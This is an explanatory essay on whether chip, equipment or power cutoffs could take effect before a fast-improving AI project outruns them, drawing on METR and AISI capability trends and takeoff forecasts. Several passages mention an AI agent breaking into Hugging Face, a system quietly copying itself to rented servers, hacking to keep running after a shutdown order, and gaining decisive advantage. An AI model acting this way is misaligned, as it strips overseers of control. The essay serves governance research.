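# Can a supply cutoff take effect before a fast-growing AI project outruns it?

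## What does it mean for a supply cutoff to arrive in time?

A supply cutoff is a deliberate stop to an input that an AI project needs, such as chips, chipmaking equipment, spare parts, fuel or electricity. The European Union, for example, could halt exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. TSMC uses the machines in Taiwan to produce the AI processors that Nvidia designs in the United States. A blog post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, calls this supply chain fragile because several of its links have no backup.

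Suppose an AI project outside Europe starts improving fast enough to alarm European governments, and they halt exports of chipmaking machines. The project's data centers keep running on the chips they have, and TSMC keeps making more with the equipment it already owns. Months or years may pass before the project runs short of chips, and its AI keeps improving in the meantime. The cutoff is useful only if the shortage comes before the AI has advanced too far for a shortage to hold it back.

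### What an AI project takes from outside

The outside inputs include energy, internet and utility infrastructure, raw materials, several kinds of semiconductor, cloud computing, data centers, capital, data, markets and talent, according to the Bennett School in Cambridge (2026). The physical items are the easiest to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to hand over chips, and inspectors can count them. Data, algorithms and trained models are too easy to copy to be detected, withheld or counted in the same way.

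The physical items also come from few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one supplier holds the whole market. Leading-edge lithography, the printing step, scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Cloud hosting scores only 1,410. The threat is losing one of the upstream inputs altogether. Akimitsu finds that a price rise in one would hardly matter, because each is a small share of the final product's cost.

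How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on more than the supplier's market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that determine a supplier's power: the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to approve a substitute, the stocks on hand, and the time it takes to build new capacity. Two of these are lengths of time, and dividing the stocks by the rate at which the project uses them shows how long they would last. The paper also notes that the United States, home to many of the leading design, software and cloud companies, relies heavily on Asian fabrication, memory and packaging. Even a US project therefore has foreign suppliers who could stop supplying it.

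A cutoff can come from foreign suppliers acting against a national or corporate project, or from a government shutting down a project or system on its own soil. In July 2026, after an AI agent acting without human direction broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to the German broadcaster DW, the sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order a company to shut down a model when control is lost. Such an order works if the company obeys and can still stop the system. If not, the government's next option is to cut the electricity supply. A host government can reach the power lines and doesn't need foreign allies to agree, so it can avoid a delay that may hold up a group of supplier countries for a long time.

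### Four delays and one window

Detection is the time until someone able to raise the alarm knows that the project has become dangerous. Decision is the time a government then takes to resolve on a cutoff. Coordination lasts until enough suppliers act together that the project cannot simply buy elsewhere. Binding time runs from the start of the cutoff until it measurably slows, halts or shuts down the project. The response window is the time available before a cutoff would come too late to change the outcome. A cutoff arrives in time if

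detection + decision + coordination + binding time − overlap < response window

with both sides counted from the same moment, the start of the dangerous development. The left-hand side is the response time.

An invented example shows how overlapping the stages saves time. Officials take four months to notice the project, two to decide on a cutoff and six to coordinate with allies, and the cutoff takes another twelve to bind. If each stage waits for the one before, the response takes 24 months. If officials start sounding out allies after three months, based on early warnings, the joint cutoff begins in month nine instead of month twelve, and the response takes 21 months.

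Detection and decision can also overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the underlying problem. Coordination and binding overlap when one supplier moves first. The Dutch institute Clingendael recounts that the United States restricted chip technology for China in October 2022 and that the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own rules in 2023, so the American restrictions were in force while the coalition was still forming.

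Binding cannot start until someone stops delivering. Starting the diplomacy early may also alert the project, which can then stockpile, and a larger stock lengthens the binding time. This could cancel out some of the three months saved in the invented example.

### Slowing growth, stopping growth, stopping operations

"Binding" can mean that the project's AI improves more slowly, that it stops improving but keeps running, or that it stops running. The same cutoff can slow improvement within months but take years to stop the AI from running.

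Suppose a project plans to double its stock of AI chips within a year, but its supply of new chips is cut off completely. The first missed deliveries hold back the expansion, so growth in computing power slows within months. The project's capabilities can still grow, because better software gets more out of the same hardware. Effective compute, which is hardware computing power multiplied by software efficiency, accounts for both. Operations would stop only once the installed chips wore out.

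AI chips wear out slowly, to judge by the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors. Over 54 days, faulty processors and memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates this to a failure rate of about 9% a year, or 27% over three years. On that estimate, nearly three quarters of the chips would still work three years after the last delivery. The true loss could be smaller, because an interruption does not always mean a dead chip. It could also be larger, because failures probably become more common with age, and an unnamed Google architect quoted in the same article expects such chips to last only one to three years.

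The big cloud companies use a longer figure in their accounts, assuming a useful life of six years for their servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the real useful life is much shorter, partly because of heat and electrical stress and partly because new chips make three-year-old ones uneconomic. The economic reason matters much less in a cutoff, because a project that cannot buy new chips has a strong incentive to keep its old ones running.

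A power cut reverses the order. Operations stop first, and almost at once, unless the data center generates its own electricity on site.

Which kind of binding is enough depends on which system governments fear. Slowing a project's growth may give them the time they want if the system has yet to be built, but a shortage of new chips does little about one that is already running. The controls on China, for example, may have slowed its chipmaking but did not stop it. Clingendael writes that their effect remains contested, and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has reportedly produced 5-nanometer circuits, which many had thought impossible without the latest Western machines.

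### From months of delay to growth in capability

A response time of twelve months is short or long depending on how fast the AI improves. If a measure of capability doubles at a constant rate, the conversion is simple:

number of doublings = delay ÷ doubling time

growth factor = 2 raised to the number of doublings

A doubling time always has to specify its measure, because different measures of the same AI can double at different rates. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need for the task. Researchers have measured doubling times close to seven months and 4.3 months for the time horizon. A doubling time of one month is a hypothetical fast case.

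| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 7-fold | about 4,000-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 48-fold | about 17 million-fold |

In the twelve-month row, a doubling time of 7 months gives 1.7 doublings and one of 4.3 months gives 2.8, while the fast case gives 12. Suppose that when the delay begins, the model can do work that would take a skilled person one working day. A year later, it can do work that would take that person a little over three working days at the slowest rate, about seven at the middle rate, and about 4,000, or about 16 years, at the fastest. Governments that planned a cutoff around the original model would be dealing with a stronger version of a familiar tool at the two slower rates, but would have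 no plans for the model produced at the fastest rate.

Shortening the delay matters more when growth is fast. Shortening it by one month lowers the final capability level by about a tenth if capability doubles every seven months, and by half if it doubles every month. The people imposing the cutoff do not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many political institutions keep rigid schedules, so when technology advances faster, they have fewer working hours to deal with each invention.

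The table assumes a constant doubling time. If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, the doublings may come faster, and the table would then understate the growth. It would overstate the growth if the cutoff starts to limit the project during the delay.

### Takeoff

The assumption of a constant rate is most doubtful during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and forecasters still use his categories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) restates them for policymakers.

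Bostrom expects a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, to give governments time to try one approach after another, train new experts and build new security systems. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond but little time to analyze the situation or solve complicated coordination problems, so they must rely on existing institutions. Bostrom adds that a host state or a dominant foreign power might nationalize or shut down a project that showed signs of takeoff, which is close to the two cases here. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome may be settled before anyone notices anything. Only preparations made beforehand can help, except perhaps for a simple action like opening the nuclear suitcase.

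If a response takes a year or two, there is plenty of time for it in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. The length of each delay matters in a moderate takeoff, because "months or years" could be shorter or longer than the response time.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. He argued that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Past a point he calls the crossover, most of that effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, one host was not convinced, because interest and investment rise for many technologies without any one project coming to rival the rest of the world in the useful work it can put into itself.

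*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises the newer objection that an AI which needs new physical technology must test its ideas, and physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. The paper makes an exception for digital work, where tests can be quick. Much AI research is digital work, so the objection is stronger against a sudden leap in factories or weapons than against a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software without any new chips.

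### Where the window ends

One possible deadline for a cutoff is the point at which its target gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". After that, no one could enforce the cutoff. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country might gain such a lead through economic growth alone, and why losing trade might not prevent it. No country can make advanced chips by itself without a large short-term loss of productivity. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level.

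Making up that loss takes 1.6 doublings of output, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and eleven days if it doubles every week. This calculation assumes that output keeps growing at the same rate after the cutoff. That assumption is weak, because a country that has to reinvent ASML's machines before it can make more chips may lose its growth rate as well as its output.

The window for a cutoff can also close without anyone becoming dominant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI: chips spread too widely to track, better algorithms cut the computing power that a dangerous model needs, or somebody trains such a model and it gets out. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI processors, but a single cluster of just a few can run it. Stopping shipments to a giant data center would then be too late,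 even if the project were still years from self-sufficiency.

The window may also shrink while governments deliberate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a case in which it shrinks month by month because computing power keeps growing even during an agreed pause. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come, and recommends that governments act early, while restraint still requires little sacrifice.

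## How fast do AI capabilities double, and could the doublings speed up?

The best-known measurements of how fast AI improves come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon at a 50% success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses more than two hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length:

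chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

Here t is the human time, and METR chooses a and b to match the model's results. The time horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 50%, which occurs when log t equals a ÷ b.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

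Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of an employer's existing systems, so METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for a day.

### From seven months to about four

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. When METR remeasured 14 models on the new set, the doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

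| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The 4.3-month doubling time that many forecasters now use is the 131-day estimate based on data since 2023. Starting from 2024 instead gives a doubling time of less than three months, but that estimate is based on fewer models.

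The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks, gives another reason for caution. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but that beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may come from models moving through this easier range.

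The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because all of that growth was beyond it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of a little over five hours. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

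A different set of tasks shows the same pattern. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an AI model's estimates of human working time, puts the doubling time at 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. A government planning a cutoff therefore knows the pace of progress better than the current level of capability. At 4.3 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in that level equals about five months of progress, as long as some of the delays in a response.

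The newest models are the hardest to measure. When METR tested Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought this was much too low. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

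In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities still follow an exponential trend.

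### Hacking skill and computing power

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

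Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process.

The research firm Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten security professionals and found somewhat slower growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's data on software tasks since late 2024, at 80% reliability, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included.

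As of early 2025, the effective compute used to train a model was doubling about every three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Part of this growth comes from better software, so the stock of chips grows more slowly.

These figures are not interchangeable. Over a year, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives sixfold growth, one of 4.3 months gives sevenfold growth and one of three months gives sixteenfold growth. The starting levels differ even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's hacking test and about two hours in METR's software test, partly because AISI requires an 80% success rate and METR 50%. A model whose horizon doubles also doesn't necessarily do twice as much research, earn twice as much money or become twice as hard to stop.

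The kind of cutoff determines which measure is relevant to a project's ability to resist it. If foreign suppliers withhold chips, the project needs either better software or its own chip factories. The software time horizon is a rough guide to how soon AI can supply the better software, but none of these measures tests whether AI can build a chip factory. The stock of working chips, the only one of these quantities that a chip cutoff directly restricts, also matters because it limits how many copies of the AI can run and how many experiments they can do.

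Hacking skill matters more when a host government tries to shut down a system within its borders, because a system that can break into other computers might keep running on them. AISI tested this skill on two simulated company networks, with the attacker given a foothold at the start. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. The networks were small and nobody defended them, so AISI doesn't draw conclusions about well-protected systems.

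### Three feedback loops

All these trends could speed up if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Forethought, a research organization, divides that work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and all other AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

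Each loop includes a wait before an improvement pays off, and Forethought estimated these waits along with the chance that the loop would accelerate.

| Loop | Wait before improvements pay off | Chance it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
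| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The odds apply only if AI has fully automated the work in question and no regulation or conflict interferes. Forethought calls its numbers very rough.

A cutoff of chips and equipment affects the slower loops most. The chip-production loop needs lithography machines and other tools that the project can't yet make. In the chip-technology loop, AI can design a better chip without foreign help, but the design doesn't speed anything up until a factory makes the chip. If TSMC refuses to make it, the loop stops. The software loop can continue on the installed chips until a power cut, which would stop all three loops, but the project may run short of computing power for its experiments.

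The software feedback loop, which a chip cutoff can't directly interrupt, therefore also has the shortest delays, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first. Foreign suppliers could block new chip factories, but by the time AI can help build them, it may have been improving its own software for months or years.

### How much AI research AI already does

In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the difference (summarized by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from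 the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, citing the risk of helping other developers.

If the same speedup applied to time horizons, a doubling time of four months would shrink to two. This is a rough conversion, because the evidence Mowshowitz describes comes from a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

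Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra did not work on the assessment. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

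The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a simpler quantity, how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In August 2026, the group described an estimate by its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the speedup at twofold and assumed that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. At a twentyfold speedup, an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. To reach that point, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. In staff surveys at Anthropic, the reported speedup grew faster, from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, but employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

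AI is much weaker at tasks that call for judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on code and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Choosing among thousands of possible experiments takes that kind of judgment, so this weakness could slow the software loop even after AI writes all the code.

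### What happens when each doubling is shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the tenth about a month and a half. The time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

which gives 26 months for ten doublings. At a constant four months they would take 40.

| Months elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
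|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | about 400-fold |
| 36 | about 500-fold | about 4 million-fold |

After a year, the accelerating project has grown tenfold and the other eightfold. An observer whose measurements could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 couldn't tell the two apart, and would have no firm evidence of acceleration. A year later, the accelerating project is six times further ahead.

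Acceleration also means that capability grows more before the cutoff takes effect if the response starts late. Capability grows tenfold during a 12-month response that begins at the outset, and 40-fold during one that begins a year later.

The formula can't hold forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months. Forethought estimates that software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching its limit, which is about 40 doublings.

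The choice of 10% has some basis in an estimate, cited by Forethought, that every doubling of the research that goes into AI software produces 1.2 doublings of output. At that rate, each doubling of output takes about 1.78 times as much research as the last. But if AI does all the research, it also does twice as much per month after each doubling. The next doubling therefore takes about 11% less time than the one before (1.78 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89).

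The estimate of 1.2 is highly uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress speeds up if the figure is above 1 and slows down if it is below, and Forethought treats the two as almost equally likely. At 3.6, each doubling takes 39% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, and a software loop would soon fizzle out.

### Forecasts of takeoff

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a takeoff in which AI first automates all coding at the leading project. It then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it can replace every human researcher. From there it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, defined as surpassing the best humans by more than they surpass typical professionals. As research progresses, new ideas become harder to find, but AI also becomes better at finding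 them. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, research taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last, even without extra chips.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from full coding automation to superintelligence would take under a year and a 60% chance that it would take under three years, leaving a 40% chance of a longer takeoff or none. In August 2026 the group changed the model because most software improvements only take effect once a new AI has been trained with them. The change lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

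Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they will be less than a year apart.

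These forecasts change a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Others' timelines have also become shorter. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to 12 months.

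In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Forethought's Tom Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the view of some economists that such a shortage would stop AI from speeding up research at all. The shortage could still appear later, once AI labor is plentiful and new ideas have to wait for chips. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, which a project with a fixed stock of chips can't carry out.

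Forethought's 2025 report described two slower possibilities. In one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until better chips and more factories catch up. In the other, neither software nor chip design can keep accelerating without more factories, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes very fast only years later. Both would give foreign suppliers more influence, because the project would need their chips before the fastest growth began.

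In February 2026 METR published a slower forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It uses eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Changing one of those 33, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR published its forecast nine months before its findings at Anthropic, which suggest that 2032 is too late an estimate.

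The argument that physical experiments limit the speed of takeoff applies mainly to the chip loops. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tests this argument by simulating researchers who differ only in how well they choose what to try next. A researcher who picks the best available idea 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time. A researcher who always picked the best idea needed about 9 units of time to make every available discovery when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each test took 100.

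The simulation assumes that a smarter researcher can't shorten a test, for example by replacing it with a calculation. This is partly true of chipmaking, because someone eventually has to build the machine and see whether it works. Digital tests are quick, but requiring outside approval can still slow a smarter researcher down. When the simulated digital work included ten steps that needed approval, the smarter researcher's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

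### Three reference cases

We can compare a response with these speeds using three cases. For the two takeoffs, we assume that the whole takeoff is ten doublings of effective compute, or about a thousandfold increase. By Forethought's figures, this is roughly one jump between generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A larger increase would take longer.

**The present trend continues.** The time horizon on software tasks keeps doubling every 4.3 months, which is about sevenfold growth a year. This is the slowest of the three cases, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the leading companies may already be moving faster.

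**An 18-month takeoff.** If effective compute first doubles in three months and each later doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth, take about 19 months. The three-month figure is Forethought's recent growth rate, and the 11% follows from its central estimate of how much research effort pays off. Effective compute grows only about 11-fold in the first nine months, so most of the increase comes in the second half. If a cutoff takes effect after a year, the project has grown about 31-fold and most of the thousandfold increase is still ahead. The three-month figure includes growth from new chips, so a project that had already lost its suppliers would start more slowly.

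At the top of Forethought's range, where each doubling is 39% shorter than the last, ten doublings take seven and a half months from the same start. If full automation also doubles the initial pace, they take less than four months, and a response that starts when the takeoff does would have to finish in that time. Training a new model from scratch now takes about three months, so a takeoff this fast would need much shorter training runs or large gains from quicker methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model.

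## How long would it take outsiders to notice?

In the fastest takeoff described above, ten doublings take less than four months, so outsiders who needed half a year to notice would start responding after it was over. How long they need depends on what they are looking for. A large data center is hard to miss, but a dangerous capability in a model running there may leave no trace outside the building. Even the operators may not notice a loss of control, in which the system acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it.

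### What a data center gives away

Outsiders usually learn of a large AI computing site while it is still under construction, so finding it adds nothing to the response time. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for counting AI computing capacity, needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. The owner has to arrange for this power months in advance, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the cooling system must release. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) compares the largest sites to small cities, each using a whole power plant's worth of electricity. Chip sellers also know who their customers are.

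Outsiders learn much less about how a data center's chips are used. The same chips can answer customers' questions or do AI research. In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half their computing power for research (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). If a company moved the other half to research, its data centers would look the same from above and draw about as much power.

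Even testers with access to a model can struggle to measure its abilities, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6. Acceleration is even harder to recognize, and may look like steady growth for a year.

A loss of control is easiest to notice when it harms someone. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a strong reason to investigate. If a system quietly copied itself to rented servers and paid its bills, there might be no victim to start an investigation.

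### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders mostly judge a company by the models it sells. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders learn about some of these models sooner than others. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026. A leaked draft revealed the model about a month later, and Anthropic announced it in April.

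At a doubling time of 4.3 months, capability grows 1.2-fold during a one-month gap and threefold during a seven-month gap. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 128-fold in seven months. The same delay that now leaves outsiders discussing a model from a few months ago could then leave them unaware of a completely different kind of system.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that leading companies share information about their models, but most of that information falls under no disclosure requirement. Among the exceptions, California's SB 53, signed in 2025, required large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and to submit summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, normally every three months. But a company can only report what it has noticed, and a summary sent to one government may never reach the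 foreign governments whose suppliers would have to act.

Independent evaluators don't fully close the gap either. Anthropic, for instance, kept most of METR's strongest evidence out of the published report. AI Futures Project recommends narrowing the gap, and so does *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise hostile review of the group's plan for slowing AI down.

### Plan A's count of the world's chips

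That plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Hamamoto reports that the authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. The scenario contains the most detailed public estimate of how many AI chips a country could hide.

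The count starts with sales records. Owners who have bought the computing power of more than 10,000 H100 chips declare their purchases. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales, so analysts can compare the two lists. Each country also sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or the equivalent of about 2,800 H100s.

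About 1% of chip sales still can't be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners retired the chips. Hamamoto explains that half of the untraced chips turn up in data centers that analysts find on satellite images. For the rest, the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

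People often quote a slightly different figure, that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced. It comes from Alexander, who contributed to the scenario and wrote an introduction to it. The group's analysis of covert projects covers a narrower case, in which China starts a year before the deal and both governments are competent. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could then divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation.

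The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even these small shares would amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents. Even the low figure is twice the 100,000 processors at the top of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model in 2026, though a frontier model in 2029 would probably need many more.

AI Futures Project accepts this leftover compute because it expects a covert project to be slow. In the branch where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and, under the group's model, about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. Alexander estimates that a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. On that estimate, inspectors could take years to find the project and still be in time. But the estimate depends on the rest of the deal, which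 deliberately holds back better algorithms. If those were published, a covert project could copy them, though it couldn't copy chips.

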